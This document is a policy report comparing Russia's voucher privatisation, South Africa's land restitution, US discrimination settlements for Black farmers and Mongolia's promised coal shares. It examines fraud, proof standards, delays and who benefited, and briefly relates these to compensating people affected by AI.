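Russia had voucher funds too. By mid-1993, 550 of them held 25 million vouchers from 12 million people. Some were serious investors, such as Alpha Capital, which bought a tenth of the Bolshevik cake factory in Moscow and pressed companies to pay dividends. Many others disappeared in 1994, soon after the programme ended, and left their investors with nothing, according to ARKA's *The Worth of Voucher*.

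### What a voucher was worth

Chubais said a voucher would be worth two Volga cars. Some people exchanged theirs for jeans or vodka and others for shares in the gas monopoly Gazprom, according to Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*. The voucher fell to 3,950 roubles in March 1993, rose to nearly 50,000 a year later, and dropped to 20,000 by June 1994. In 1993 it sold for $6 or $7, and a speculator could in theory have bought every voucher in Russia for about $840 million, according to Time.

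Gazprom shows how much the timing of a sale could matter. It sold shares for vouchers in 61 regions between April and June 1994, at rates that varied by region. Suppose a voucher bought 100 shares, counted after the company split each share into 100 that autumn.

| What the owner did | Value in dollars |
|---|---|
| Sold the voucher in 1993 | 6–7 |
| Sold the voucher in June 1994 | 20.50 |
| Bought 100 shares and sold them in autumn 1994, at 24 cents | 24 |
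| Kept the shares until October 1996, at the London price of $1.575 | 157.50 |
| Kept the shares until the end of 2023, at about $1.79 | 179 |

The 1994 prices come from The Moscow Times' *As July 1 Nears, Voucher Prices Soar* and *Gazprom Share Price Fluctuates After Split*, and the London price from PREQVECA, a database of share offerings. At the London price, even 13 shares would have matched the $20.50 that a voucher fetched in June 1994. But according to *Shares*, Gazprom's own history of its stock, foreigners traded in a separate market, where prices differed greatly from those in Russia. A Russian owner probably could not have got the full $157.50.

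Selling a voucher early could be a reasonable choice. Gazprom was the programme's best-known prize, but a voucher spent at an ordinary auction bought two shares in a factory whose managers could ignore their shareholders. Families who had lost their savings to inflation needed money immediately. At least 42 million vouchers changed hands on the main Moscow exchange, though dealers must have traded some more than once, and nobody recorded street sales.

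A ban on selling like Alaska's would have stopped these families from selling too early, but it would also have strengthened company insiders. Boycko and colleagues stress that trading allowed outsiders to collect enough vouchers to challenge a company's managers. At ZIL, seven large investors bought 28% of the company, out of the 30% on offer. The American bank Salomon Brothers bought $25 million of vouchers for cash, according to a first-hand account published by The Numismatic Bibliomania Society. Concentrated ownership was therefore partly intended, but it came about because poor people sold their vouchers at a low price to buyers who could afford to wait.

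Citizens who received shares in a listed AI company would at least know the market price. That would protect them from selling far below it, but not from having to sell in a bad year.

### Loans for shares

Several of Russia's oligarchs, the businessmen who came to own its largest oil and metals companies, got their most valuable companies through a scheme known as loans for shares in 1995 and 1996. Many people blame vouchers for creating the oligarchs, but this was a different scheme, in which citizens had no part. The government borrowed money from a few banks and offered large blocks of company shares as security. When it did not repay the loans, the banks auctioned the shares, often to businesses they had ties to.

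In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) agrees with critics that the way officials carried out the scheme looked corrupt, but rejects most of the other common beliefs about it. He finds that the stakes were a small part of the market and that Soviet-era managers gained more from Russian privatisation than the oligarchs did. That fits the surveys of 1993. Insiders took over ordinary companies through the voucher programme and the concessions that came with it, before any bank lent the government money. Even so, public anger about the oligarchs has spread to privatisation as a whole, as The Irish Times describes in *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*.

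### Was the design to blame?

Ellerman (2001), in *Lessons from Eastern Europe's Voucher Privatization*, argues that voucher privatisation was doomed from the beginning. In *Transitional Heresies of a Devil's Advocate*, Ellerman disputes the claim that speed required vouchers, arguing that voucher programmes can be slow and that companies can be sold quickly one at a time. The Czech programme took nearly four years from its first preparations to its last round. Lack of cash was not a decisive obstacle to sales either, since buyers can pay in instalments out of a company's earnings, much as West German owners paid their levy. By then development agencies had promoted vouchers from Slovenia to Mongolia, which later promised all its citizens shares in a coal company.

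Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they conclude that it leads to massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling shareholders enrich themselves at the company's expense, unless a country already has the means to stop it. Russia lacked courts and regulators able to prevent this. Their criticism is partly about the sale of the largest companies to a few businessmen, which the voucher scheme did not cause. They also accept that managers would have stolen from companies that stayed state-owned, though perhaps less.

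Defenders reply that managers already controlled Russian companies in 1992, and that parliament would not have passed a programme that removed them. That year, budget subsidies were about 22% of national output and cheap central bank credit another 21%, so a manager could often earn more by lobbying than by making better products. The managers' lobby had also supervised the writing of the bankruptcy law. No method of handing out shares could have fixed these problems. Boycko and colleagues never claimed that privatisation alone would, and they wrote in 1993 that real changes inside companies had barely begun.

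Comparisons between countries partly support the defenders. An IMF article (1999) by John Nellis found good results from privatisation in Central Europe and the Baltic states, and worrying ones farther east, where public institutions were generally weaker. But Boycko and colleagues themselves report that many Polish state companies had begun to restructure before privatisation, under competition and strict supervision by banks. So a country could delay privatisation without halting reform, at least if its government controlled credit. The Czech Republic had a far stronger state and more competition than Russia, yet fund managers still looted companies there.

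Brown and Earle note in a survey of the Russian dispute that people took extreme positions before many companies had changed hands. The two explanations are also more closely linked than the argument suggests. Someone who buys a whole company can supervise it in person, but the holder of two shares depends almost entirely on auditors, courts and honest share registers. Vouchers spread ownership so thinly that they increased the need for these protections, which were missing.

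Researchers still disagree about whether those protections could have come later. Boycko and colleagues expected private owners to become a political force against state interference. Kraakman and colleagues think that people who had grown rich by stripping companies of their assets used the money to block laws that would have stopped them. The Czech Republic created a securities regulator in 1998, four years after the last voucher round.

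## South Africa's land restitution since 1994

South Africa's restitution programme gives land or compensation to people who lost land after 19 June 1913 because of racially discriminatory laws or practices. Parliament set it up in 1994, a few months after the election that ended white minority rule. Claims were due by 31 December 1998, and officials are still processing them. South Africa has mostly paid landowners the market price, so taxpayers have borne the cost, whereas Japan fixed a price whose value inflation then wiped out.

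Restitution is one of three parts of South African land reform. Redistribution provides land or grants to people who need land, whether or not their families ever lost any. Secure tenure protects people who live on land that someone else owns. These people include labour tenants, who work for a farmer in return for the right to live on and use part of the farm. Labour tenants could also apply to own their plots. Parliament of South Africa (2026) reported in August that almost 9,000 of these applications were outstanding. In November the Land Court ordered the land reform department to list the applications it had never told landowners about (Broughton, 2026, *Land Court keeps lost labour tenant claims alive*).

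### Who could claim

The Natives Land Act, which took effect on 19 June 1913, barred Black Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. Later governments enlarged the reserves but also forced people out of farms, towns and suburbs. The best-known estimate is that they removed about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983.

The 1913 starting date excludes claims to land taken during the two and a half centuries of conquest after Dutch settlers arrived in 1652. The government argued in a 1997 policy paper that older claims would mostly rest on membership of a tribal kingdom and could revive ethnic conflict. Critics reply that the 1913 law largely gave legal force to conquests that had already happened, so the programme leaves out most of the original loss. A few communities won claims despite this limit. In 2003 the Constitutional Court ruled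 that the people of the Richtersveld, in the far north-west, had kept their land rights when Britain annexed the area in 1847 and lost them only after diamonds were discovered there in the 1920s.

Claimants do not need a title deed. South Africa's *Restitution of Land Rights Act, 1994* covers sharecroppers, labour tenants, people with customary rights and anyone who had occupied land for at least ten years before losing it. People who received fair compensation at the time cannot claim. If several descendants claim, they divide the award by family line. For example, if a man's son left one child and his daughter left three, and all four grandchildren claim a payment of 120,000 rand, the son's child gets 60,000 rand and the daughter's children get 20,000 rand each.

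### From claim to settlement

A claimant had to describe the land, the right that the family or community had lost, and the remedy sought. Anyone claiming for a community also had to show authority to represent it. If members disputed that authority, the Commission on Restitution of Land Rights could list the members and arrange a vote of all the adults.

The Commission then investigates. If a claim looks valid, the Commission publishes a notice and informs the landowner, who must then notify the Commission before selling or developing the land. Most claims end in a negotiated settlement. When a settlement returns private land, the state usually buys it from the owner first. The other claims go to the Land Court, which can return the land, grant a right in other state land or award compensation.

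People lodged just over 63,000 claims by the deadline, according to GroundUp's *28 years later, thousands of land claims are still outstanding* (2026). Officials later split some of them, and by 2007 the government was reporting nearly 80,000. The latest official totals, in *Government's Restitution Programme makes progress* (2026) from the state news agency SAnews, add up to almost 89,000 claims, so the splitting probably continued.

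| Restitution programme, 1995 to December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| Claims settled | 83,721 |
| Claims from before the 1998 deadline still outstanding | 5,245 |
| Households that benefited | 468,761 |
| Land returned | 3.9 million hectares |
| Cost of that land | R27 billion |
| Cash compensation | R27.6 billion |
| Grants to develop returned land | R5.5 billion |

The land returned is about 5% of the 77.6 million hectares that Agribook's *Progress of Land Reform in South Africa* assumes white farmers owned in 1994. The new government had hoped to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years, through both restitution and redistribution.

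For the 2026/27 financial year the Commission has a budget of R3.8 billion, a little over $200 million, and plans to settle 307 claims. GroundUp estimated in August that settling the remaining 5,160 claims would take at least 15 years. In the previous year the Commission settled 239 claims and spent only R1.9 billion of its R4.2 billion budget, according to provisional figures in the Parliament of South Africa's *Land Reform Committee to Adopts Preliminary Budgetary Review and Recommendations Report*. At 239 claims a year the backlog would last more than 21 years, so GroundUp's estimate may be optimistic.

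The remaining claims also cost far more. The minister told Parliament that the government would spend R2.5 billion on settling claims in 2026/27, or about R8 million for each planned settlement, compared with an average of about R0.7 million over the life of the programme. Inflation explains part of the gap, and some of the money will go on settlements agreed earlier, but officials also dealt with many of the simplest claims first. The minister blames the delays on owners who dispute claims or reject offers, complications over communal land, slow courts and too few staff.

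### Why most claimants took cash

In December 2024 the minister said that 56,040 claims had ended in compensation and 8,314 in the return of land (Daniels 2024, *Tight budget derails land restitution*). These figures leave out more than a fifth of settled claims. Counting claims also overstates the role of cash, because an urban claim often concerned one household while a rural claim could cover a whole community. The state has spent almost equal sums on cash and on land.

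Most urban claimants could not realistically get their old homes back. The apartheid government had demolished whole neighbourhoods, and other people now lived or worked on the land. Claimants were often old and poor, and many had rebuilt their lives elsewhere by the time the state made an offer. Officials relied heavily on standard payments for urban claims, which saved them from valuing demolished houses one by one. Former tenants in District Six, the Cape Town neighbourhood that the government began clearing in the late 1960s, could take R17,500. This was a useful sum, but far less than the price of a house in central Cape Town.

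Claimants who waited for land or a house could fare worse. In 2000, the state settled the claim of families removed from the West Bank area of East London and promised them homes. No houses have been built and about 2,000 beneficiaries are still waiting, according to allAfrica's *Not a Single House Has Been Built for Land Claimants* (2026). Many of the original claimants have died. Other people have since occupied the site, and the city and the national housing agency blame each other for failing to clear and secure it.

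Researchers know less about how people fared after taking the money. The legal scholar Bernadette Atuahene interviewed about 150 people who had been through the process for her 2014 book *We Want What's Ours*. Many thought the payments were too small to make up for what they had lost. How the Commission treated them strongly affected whether they felt it had restored their dignity, and long silences from officials were especially harmful. Interviews can explain why people were disappointed, but they can't show how much better or worse off cash recipients were than similar families who got nothing.

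### Reopening the list

Many people missed the 1998 deadline for lodging claims, as thousands of Black farmers in the United States missed the deadline for their discrimination settlement. In 2011 the department held a workshop for nearly 1,300 delegates, many of whom wanted claims reopened. Parliament reopened them for five years from 1 July 2014. A government assessment had predicted about 397,000 valid new claims.

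Reopening land claims worried people who were still waiting for their earlier claims to be settled. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Land Access Movement of South Africa and Others v Chairperson* (2016) explains that new claimants could claim land that others had already claimed or received, because the new law did not protect earlier settlements. The law required the Commission to give older claims "priority" but did not define the word. Some communities feared that traditional leaders would claim land that the state had already returned to its residents.

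In July 2016 the court struck the law down because Parliament's upper house had not consulted the public properly. The nine provinces had less than a month to deal with a complicated bill. Legislators did not turn up in East London. At a four-hour hearing in Mthatha, in the Eastern Cape, they presented the bill after four others and handed out copies only in English.

People had by then lodged about 130,000 new claims, according to Mail & Guardian's *Mzwanele Nyhontso* (2025). The court let these claims stand but barred the Commission from processing them until it had finished the old ones or Parliament had passed a new law. Parliament did not pass one within the two years the court suggested, and the court considered the claims again in 2019 (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Case CCT40/15A*). People who claimed in 2014 may therefore wait until the 2040s before anyone examines their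 claims, and GroundUp expects that many of those removed from District Six will die before then.

Latecomers are a much worse problem for land than for shares. Admitting new shareholders to an Alaska Native corporation slightly lowers everyone else's dividend, but if a second family claims a farm, one of the two may lose all of it.

### Fraud, overpayment and elite capture

In 2017, a High Level Panel appointed by Parliament's leaders and chaired by former president Kgalema Motlanthe reported on how well laws passed since 1994 were working. It calculated that, at 560 claims a year, the Commission would need at least 35 years to complete the claims lodged before 1999, including those settled but not yet carried out. If Parliament reopened the process and the expected 397,000 claims arrived, they would take 709 years at the same rate.

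The panel reported that experts saw corrupt officials, the diversion of money to elites, weak political will and a lack of skills as more serious obstacles to land reform than the need to pay compensation. The Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body, has since recovered R306 million and referred 611 cases to prosecutors, according to a briefing reported by Parliament of South Africa (2026). These figures cover land reform and rural development together, so the extent of fraud in restitution alone is unclear.

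Urban claimants had little reason to exaggerate because payments were standard, so a bigger house did not necessarily bring a larger payment. Rural claimants had more reason to exaggerate because each extra hectare was valuable and old boundaries were often uncertain.

Market purchases can also favour sellers. A restitution claim is for a particular piece of land, so officials can't buy a cheaper farm instead, as they can in redistribution, and the owner can hold out for more. In 2012 the Land Claims Court, the Land Court's predecessor, valued MalaMala, a luxury game reserve beside the Kruger National Park, at about R790 million and declined to order its return because of the cost. The next year the government bought it for the claimants for more than R900 million. Parliament has since created a Valuer-General, whose office values land for the programme independently of the officials who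 negotiate.

Elites can also capture the benefits after land is returned. Rural communities usually hold returned land through communal property associations, whose members elect a committee to manage it. Thumbathis (2026), in *Land is back but prosperity isn't*, blames badly governed associations for leaving large areas underused. According to Nyhontso, in *Land Reform and Rural Development Dept Budget Vote 2025/26, NCOP*, the minister received complaints from the eastern province of Mpumalanga that land reform was benefiting people other than the claimants, and sent officials to explain to members their rights. Poor members find it hard to check an association's accounts and, like Alaska Native shareholders, they cannot simply sell their stake and leave.

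Since 2006, the state has mostly carried out redistribution by buying farms and leasing them out while keeping ownership. A 2019 study by Farai Mtero and colleagues at the University of the Western Cape found that well-off and politically connected people had obtained many of these leases. The account that holds the farms is owed about R895 million in rent, and Parliament's committee found more than R1 billion of irregular spending in it. In South African public accounting, spending is "irregular" if officials broke spending rules, whether or not theft was involved.

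### A study of land grants

The best-known statistical evidence on whether recipients benefited concerns redistribution. *Poverty and Land Redistribution* (2014), by Malcolm Keswell and Michael Carter, studies a programme that began in 2001 and gave people grants to buy farmland. Beneficiaries had to contribute their own money or labour, and larger contributions earned larger grants.

Keswell and Carter compared households that had received land with applicants who were still waiting for it, because people who apply for land differ from the general population. If the wait depended mostly on how fast officials worked, the two groups should have been similar apart from the land.

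On average, receiving land raised a household's consumption per person by about 25%. Consumption fell at first, probably because families were putting money and effort into their farms, but after three or four years it was about 50% higher than before the transfer.

These are large gains for poor families, and they suggest that a survey taken in the first year would have shown failure. But better-organised applicants may have got their land sooner, which would exaggerate the effect. The results also come from people who had chosen to farm and contributed to the cost, whereas a restitution claimant who inherits a share of a community's land may not want to farm.

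### Buying land at the market price

The government adopted the principle of "willing buyer, willing seller" during a negotiated transition, while white landowners still held considerable economic power and foreign investors were watching closely. The 1996 Constitution did not require this principle. Section 25 requires compensation to be "just and equitable", and market value is only one factor, along with the land's current use, how the owner acquired it, past state subsidies and the purpose of the expropriation.

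Courts have nevertheless stayed close to market value. In 2016 the Land Claims Court awarded R1.5 million for land worth R1.8 million that a labour tenant had claimed. The following year the Supreme Court of Appeal restored the R1.8 million, finding no good reason for the reduction.

The governing African National Congress then tried to amend the Constitution to make explicit that the state could pay nothing for expropriated land in some cases. In December 2021 the amendment won 204 votes, short of the 267 it needed. The Democratic Alliance opposed it to protect property rights, while the radical Economic Freedom Fighters voted against it because they wanted the state to take custody of all land.

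### The Expropriation Act

President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law instead on 22 December 2024, and the government published it on 24 January 2025, according to Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*. It replaces an apartheid-era law of 1975. It allows "nil compensation" for land expropriated in the public interest if that is just and equitable, and gives examples:

- the owner is not using the land and is mainly waiting for its price to rise
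- a public body got the land free and does not need it
- the owner has abandoned it
- the state has invested at least as much in the land as it is worth

A separate clause allows nil compensation when labour tenants claim the land they live on. In February 2025 US President Donald Trump cited the law when he cut aid to South Africa.

The Democratic Alliance (DA) challenged the law in court although it governs in coalition with Ramaphosa's party. It calls the powers vague and sweeping, says Parliament followed a defective process, and warns that the powers threaten every family's home (Democratic Alliance, 2026). The Afrikaner lobby group AfriForum mainly attacks the clauses on nil compensation, which it considers unconstitutional. The law's list of land that may qualify for nil compensation is open-ended, so owners cannot be certain which other land a court might add.

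On the other side, the Association for Rural Advancement (AFRA), a land rights group, argues that equality under the Constitution includes repairing past wrongs, and that land reform may justify calculating compensation differently. AFRA (2026) says that paying little or nothing is critical, though not a solution in itself, and that the disputed clauses have a limited effect.

The examples suggest that the law would have a limited effect on restitution. Most claimed farms are in use, so their owners could still expect payment. The law might help more by giving the state a credible alternative when an owner demands too much. But the Commission left more than half its budget unspent last year, which supports the panel's view that price is not the main obstacle. The Commission also lacks staff and has to decide between communities with competing claims, and paying less for land would not solve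 either problem.

The law is still not in force, because Ramaphosa has not set a starting date. The Common Sense's *Expropriation Act is Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that he conceded in court papers that parts of section 19 are unconstitutional, because they mistakenly allow the state to take land before the owner can challenge the expropriation in court. He asked the court to correct the wording. Three judges of the Western Cape High Court heard the challenges together from 3 to 7 August 2026, and AfriForum asked them to strike the law down.

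## Discrimination payments to Black farmers in the United States since 1999

Two court settlements, approved in 1999 and 2011, promised more than $2 billion to Black farmers for racial discrimination by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). A later programme, open to farmers of any race, paid another $2 billion in 2024. Many Black farmers were claiming for loans they had never received, which leave few records, whereas people in South Africa claimed land that officials could find on a map.

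### Discrimination in farm lending

USDA runs loan and aid programmes for farmers, and in the 1980s and 1990s county committees decided who got help. A loan official could ruin a farmer without refusing a loan. *Discrimination at USDA* (Schneider, 2013), a law professor's reply to press criticism of the discrimination settlements, describes loans too small to work with and planting money that arrived in summer, long after planting time. Some officials told applicants the money had run out but did not mention the waiting list for new funds.

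*The Pigford Cases* (Cowan and Feder, 2013), a report for Congress, cites a USDA-commissioned study which found that from 1990 to 1995, loans to Black men averaged $4,000, or 25%, less than loans to white men, and Black farmers got under 1% of disaster payments. The study's consultants could not easily explain the gaps because USDA's data were so poor.

How much discrimination remained by the mid-1990s is less clear. An April 2013 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Federal spigot flows as farmers claim bias*, cites two 1997 government reports that found no evidence of continuing, systematic bias. One found that officials had refused loans to 16% of minority applicants and 10% of white applicants, and attributed the gap to factors such as bad credit. But bad credit could itself result from earlier discrimination, and the other report concluded that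 past bias had caused Black farmers to lose significant land and income.

USDA closed its civil rights office in 1983, and complaints piled up unanswered. In August 1997 Timothy Pigford and other Black farmers sued the agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman. The law they relied on gave victims only two years to sue, so Congress waived the limit for older complaints. Judge Paul Friedman approved a settlement of the case, *Pigford v. Glickman*, in April 1999.

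### Two standards of proof

The settlement covered African Americans who had farmed, or tried to farm, between 1981 and 1996, had applied to USDA for credit or benefits, and had complained of discrimination by July 1997. Claimants could choose between two procedures.

| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Substantial evidence, meaning a reasonable basis for finding discrimination | Preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not |
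| Award for a refused or mishandled loan | $50,000, plus $12,500 towards tax and relief from USDA debt | Actual damages, set by an arbitrator |
| Eligible claimants | 22,552 | 169 |
| Successful claimants | 15,645 (69%) | 104 (62%) |

Judge Friedman described the Track A payment as "virtually automatic" for people with little or no documentary evidence, but claimants had to name a white farmer in a similar position whom USDA had treated better. A farmer might know that a neighbour had received a loan but not how much the neighbour had asked for or what security he had offered.

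USDA routinely threw away failed loan applications after three years, and the farmers' lawyers said 90% of their clients had no records either. The National Black Farmers Association and Environmental Working Group, which campaigned for the farmers, say USDA had already compiled comparisons of white and Black applicants but left claimants to reconstruct them. West Germany, by contrast, had set up offices to help expellees prove losses without documents.

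Adjudicators at first approved 59% of Track A claims, according to *National Statistics Regarding Pigford v. Vilsack Track A Implementation* (2012), published by the Office of the Monitor, which oversaw the process for the court. Re-examination raised the approval rate to 69% and reversed at least 2,274 of the 9,180 initial refusals, about a quarter.

The settlement cost about $1.06 billion, of which only $44 million was debt relief. Most of the farmers interviewed by researchers at Brandeis University's Heller School said they had received no debt relief. A farmer who owed far more than $50,000 could win a claim and still lose the farm.

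### The late claims

When settlement talks began, the lawyers estimated that about 2,000 farmers might have suffered discrimination. By June 2008, about 89,000 people had asked to file after the October 1999 deadline, according to a December 2013 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General. Only about 2,700 got permission, which required showing extraordinary circumstances, such as a hurricane or being too ill to leave home. Not knowing about the settlement did not qualify, because organisers had advertised it widely. Judge Friedman criticised the farmers' lawyers for missing deadlines, and said at one point that their work bordered on malpractice.

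Congress let the latecomers sue in 2008, and in 2010 the government agreed to settle their cases for $1.25 billion. Congress approved the money that November, after several failed attempts. The second settlement again offered up to $50,000 plus tax and debt relief for claims meeting a low standard of proof, or up to $250,000 for those meeting a higher one. Only people who had already asked to file late could claim. Administrators sent out about 89,000 forms and received nearly 40,000 claims, of which about 34,000 were complete and on time. They expected to approve 17,000 to 19,000.

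The Treasury had paid the first settlement from an open-ended fund, but the second had a fixed fund of $1.25 billion. If approved claims exceeded the money available, everyone's payment would shrink. 19,000 awards of $62,500 each would use $1.19 billion, so a few thousand false claims could have reduced payments to genuine victims.

Native American farmers won a similar settlement of $760 million in 2010. Their lawyers had predicted up to 19,000 claims, but only 4,400 people filed. About 3,600 of them won around $300 million, and most of the rest was to go to non-profit groups. Schneider attributes the low number of claims to deep distrust of the government and to its decade of delay, during which potential claimants died or lost track of evidence. Forecasts of how many people would claim were badly wrong in both directions.

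### How much fraud was there?

The New York Times reported that USDA reviewers had found claims on behalf of nursery-age children and batches of claims with the same handwriting and nearly the same story. The New Neo's *Pigford, the NY Times, and the Obama administration*, a critical blog post, quotes two more of the newspaper's findings. Four-fifths of successful claimants had never had a USDA loan, so the department had no loan file to check. In 16 ZIP codes across four southern states, there were more successful claimants than there had been farms in 1997, counting owners of every race.

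Schneider replied that the article wrongly implied that every claimant was paid, and that some of its examples clearly came from claims that adjudicators had refused. Tom Vilsack, then agriculture secretary, called fraud a very small part of the programme and pointed out that courts had convicted only three claimants. The small number of convictions is weak evidence that fraud was rare, since prosecutors can seldom prove that a conversation in a loan office 20 years earlier never happened. The finding about earlier loans is also ambiguous, because someone whom USDA had always turned away would have no loan history, just like someone who invented a claim.

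Comparing claims with the farm census can also be misleading. The census counted 33,250 Black-operated farms in 1982 and 18,451 in 1997, while about 94,000 people tried to claim under the first settlement. Cowan and Feder explain that until 2002 the census counted only one operator per farm. When it began to count up to three, it counted 29,090 Black operators, and Black farming is unlikely to have grown by more than half in five years. The census also left out people who had tried to farm but failed to get a loan, and the heirs of farmers who had died, although both could claim. A farmer who gave up in 1985 would not appear in the 1997 count.

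These gaps explain how honest claims could outnumber farms, but they don't show that the claims were honest. The postal-district figures are still hard to explain away because they count only successful claimants.

The best evidence on false claims comes from the second settlement, whose officials searched all the claims for more than 50 suspicious patterns, such as shared phrases and handwriting. They found about 4,000 matches and judged that 2,500 should be refused, or roughly one in 15 of all claims. The share of false claims was probably at least this high, because such a search cannot catch well-disguised ones.

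The Inspector General's auditors also found that adjudicators were deciding similar claims differently. One claimant, asked to describe their complaint, wrote only "The USDA official in Covington County" and won provisional approval. Another wrote that he had complained to the people in the USDA office in Collins, Mississippi, and his claim was denied. The auditors found eight inconsistent decisions in a random sample of 100 and estimated about 1,370 among 17,124 provisional decisions. Officials then re-examined more than 2,000 claims and changed over 200 decisions.

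Some claims were also part of an organised fraud. In 2023 a federal judge in Arkansas sentenced seven people to prison for their part in 192 false claims under the second settlement and a parallel programme for Hispanic and women farmers, according to the IRS's *Seven defendants sentenced to federal prison in $11.5 million fraud case* (2023). The seven included four sisters who had recruited claimants and a lawyer who had represented most of the claimants. Most of the claimants had never tried to farm, but almost all the claims succeeded.

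### The price of a stricter test

Suppose 100,000 people apply for $50,000 each, and officials can choose between two tests. Under a lenient test, officials approve 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Under a strict test, they approve 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. All these rates are invented for illustration. If 20% of the claims are false:

- the lenient test pays 12,000 false claims and refuses 4,000 true ones
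- the strict test pays 2,000 false claims and refuses 32,000 true ones

The strict test therefore prevents 10,000 false payments, worth $500 million, but also refuses another 28,000 people whose claims are true, and they lose $1.4 billion. How these two amounts compare depends heavily on how many claims are false.

| Share of claims that are false | False payments the strict test prevents | Extra true claims it refuses |
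|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 31,500 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 17,500 |

If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a wrongful payment, the strict test is better only when more than about 41% of the claims are false. The threshold is higher if a wrongful refusal is worse.

If the fund were fixed at $1.25 billion, 88,000 people would receive about $14,200 each under the lenient test, and 50,000 would receive $25,000 each under the strict one. Genuine victims would receive more money in total under the strict test, but far fewer of them would be paid.

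Better checks can reduce both wrongful payments and wrongful denials. Searching claims for repeated phrases places no burden on honest claimants, whereas demanding a copy of a form that USDA has thrown away mainly hurts them.

Governments would face similar choices if they compensated only people who had lost income because of AI. A dismissed worker may have a letter as proof, but someone whom no company hired may have little evidence, much like a person who tried to farm and never got a loan.

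### When staff commit the fraud

Stricter rules for claimants do little if the staff who apply them are dishonest. The Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany (the Claims Conference) pays survivors of Nazi persecution. Over about 15 years, fraudsters took $57.3 million from two of its funds with the help of staff who processed false applications.

According to The Algemeiner's *Defendants in $57 Million Claims Conference Fraud Trial Found Guilty*, 11 of the 31 people charged were Claims Conference employees. Twenty-eight defendants pleaded guilty, and in May 2013 a jury convicted the other three, including Semen Domnitser, who had directed the programmes from 1999 to 2010. He was sentenced to eight years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Holocaust Claims Conference Director Sentenced*.

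Fox News (2015) reports that the investigation started in 2009, after the Claims Conference itself began to suspect fraud. The scheme lasted so long partly because the official in charge of checking applications was part of it. The second settlement for Black farmers had better protection against fraud by insiders. Each claim went through four or five reviews, and statisticians compared how often each adjudicator approved claims.

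### Debt relief based on race

In 2021 the American Rescue Plan Act set aside about $4 billion to pay off USDA loans held by "socially disadvantaged" farmers, which in practice meant Black, Hispanic, Native American, Asian American and Pacific Islander borrowers. They did not have to show that anyone had discriminated against them. White farmers sued, and within months federal judges in several states had blocked the payments. Congress repealed the scheme in 2022, before USDA had carried it out.

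American courts apply "strict scrutiny" when the government treats people differently by race, which means the measure must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Department of Agriculture Preferences for "Socially Disadvantaged" Groups* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, says that the only relevant interest is remedying specific, identified cases of past illegal discrimination. Officials need evidence of these cases before they act, and must also consider alternatives that do not use race, set an end date and limit the burden on other groups.

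The 2021 scheme was legally vulnerable because it treated race as sufficient proof of injury. It covered minority borrowers whom USDA had treated well but excluded farmers who no longer had loans because USDA had driven them out of business. The Alaska settlement's ancestry rule is easier to defend in court because courts generally treat benefits for Native Americans as based on the political status of tribes, not on race.

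### The 2024 payments

The law that repealed the debt relief also created a $2.2 billion fund for farmers who had experienced discrimination in USDA lending before 2021. Applicants of any race could qualify, and the maximum payment was $500,000. USDA received 61,917 applications and made 43,300 awards on 31 July 2024, worth just over $2 billion. According to *Black and minority farmers get $2 billion in payments* (Ballentine, 2024), more than 23,000 farmers received between $10,000 and $500,000. Most of the other recipients got much less.

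The new wording made the programme easier to defend in court but did not make discrimination easier to prove. USDA decided that a credible written account could be sufficient evidence on its own, and its stated policy was "to favor the farmer". The approval rate was 70%, almost the same as in the first settlement.

In September 2025 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the department had generally designed adequate checks but had not always followed them. Contractors had flagged 10,878 applications for possible fraud or error. USDA paid 563 of these, worth $5.4 million, without recording that it had resolved the concerns. It also paid $2 million to 20 people who did not qualify, and has since recovered more than half of it. USDA had until 2031 to spend the programme's funds, but senior officials insisted on paying by the end of July 2024, so staff did not finish the checks before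 paying.

The known errors are tiny compared with $2 billion, but the auditors did not reassess whether applicants had suffered discrimination, because they considered the scoring too subjective. Wrongful refusals are just as hard to count. Applicants could not appeal, although re-examination had overturned a quarter of the initial refusals in the first settlement. If the same share of the 18,617 unsuccessful applications in 2024 deserved approval, about 4,600 people were wrongly refused.

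USDA has since cited the settlements as a reason to end other help. Its *Removal of Unconstitutional Preferences Based on Race and Sex* (2025), a rule that took effect that July, dropped preferences for "socially disadvantaged" farmers from a range of programmes. USDA argued that past payments and reforms had sufficiently dealt with discrimination, so the government no longer had a compelling interest in using race.

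In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department also applied this reasoning to a waiver of fees for conservation advice, although USDA does not currently charge the fees. It accepted five other provisions because officials could apply them without regard to race or sex. In July, a federal judge ordered USDA to temporarily restore about $127 million in cancelled grants supporting Black farmers and other underserved producers (Chicago Defender, *Federal Judge Restores $127M In Grants Supporting Black Farmers*, 2026). In September, *Black farmers fought the USDA and won* (Martin, 2026) reported that some victims in Nicodemus, Kansas, a town founded by formerly enslaved people, had still received nothing.

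## Mongolia's promise of coal company shares to every citizen, 2011

In 2011 Mongolia's government promised every citizen shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the state company that manages one of the world's largest deposits of coking coal, which steelmakers use. It planned to list the company on foreign stock exchanges the following year. By December 2026 the company had not listed, and citizens still could not sell their shares on a market.

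Alaska Natives also got their shares before the oil began to flow, but Mongolia's government went further by paying out cash before the mines had earned it.

### Two parties bid for votes

The promise grew out of election campaigns. In 2004, when Mongolians were starting to expect a mining boom, the Democratic Party promised 10,000 tugriks (about $8) a month for every child (Yeung and Howes 2015, *Resources-to-Cash*). The party nearly won and joined a coalition, which at first paid 3,000 tugriks, and only to poor families.

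In 2008 the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks. Its rival, now called the Mongolian People's Party, said the country could not afford this, then promised 1.5 million, or about $1,280. Neither party explained where the money would come from. Keeping the larger promise would have cost 65% of a year's national output.

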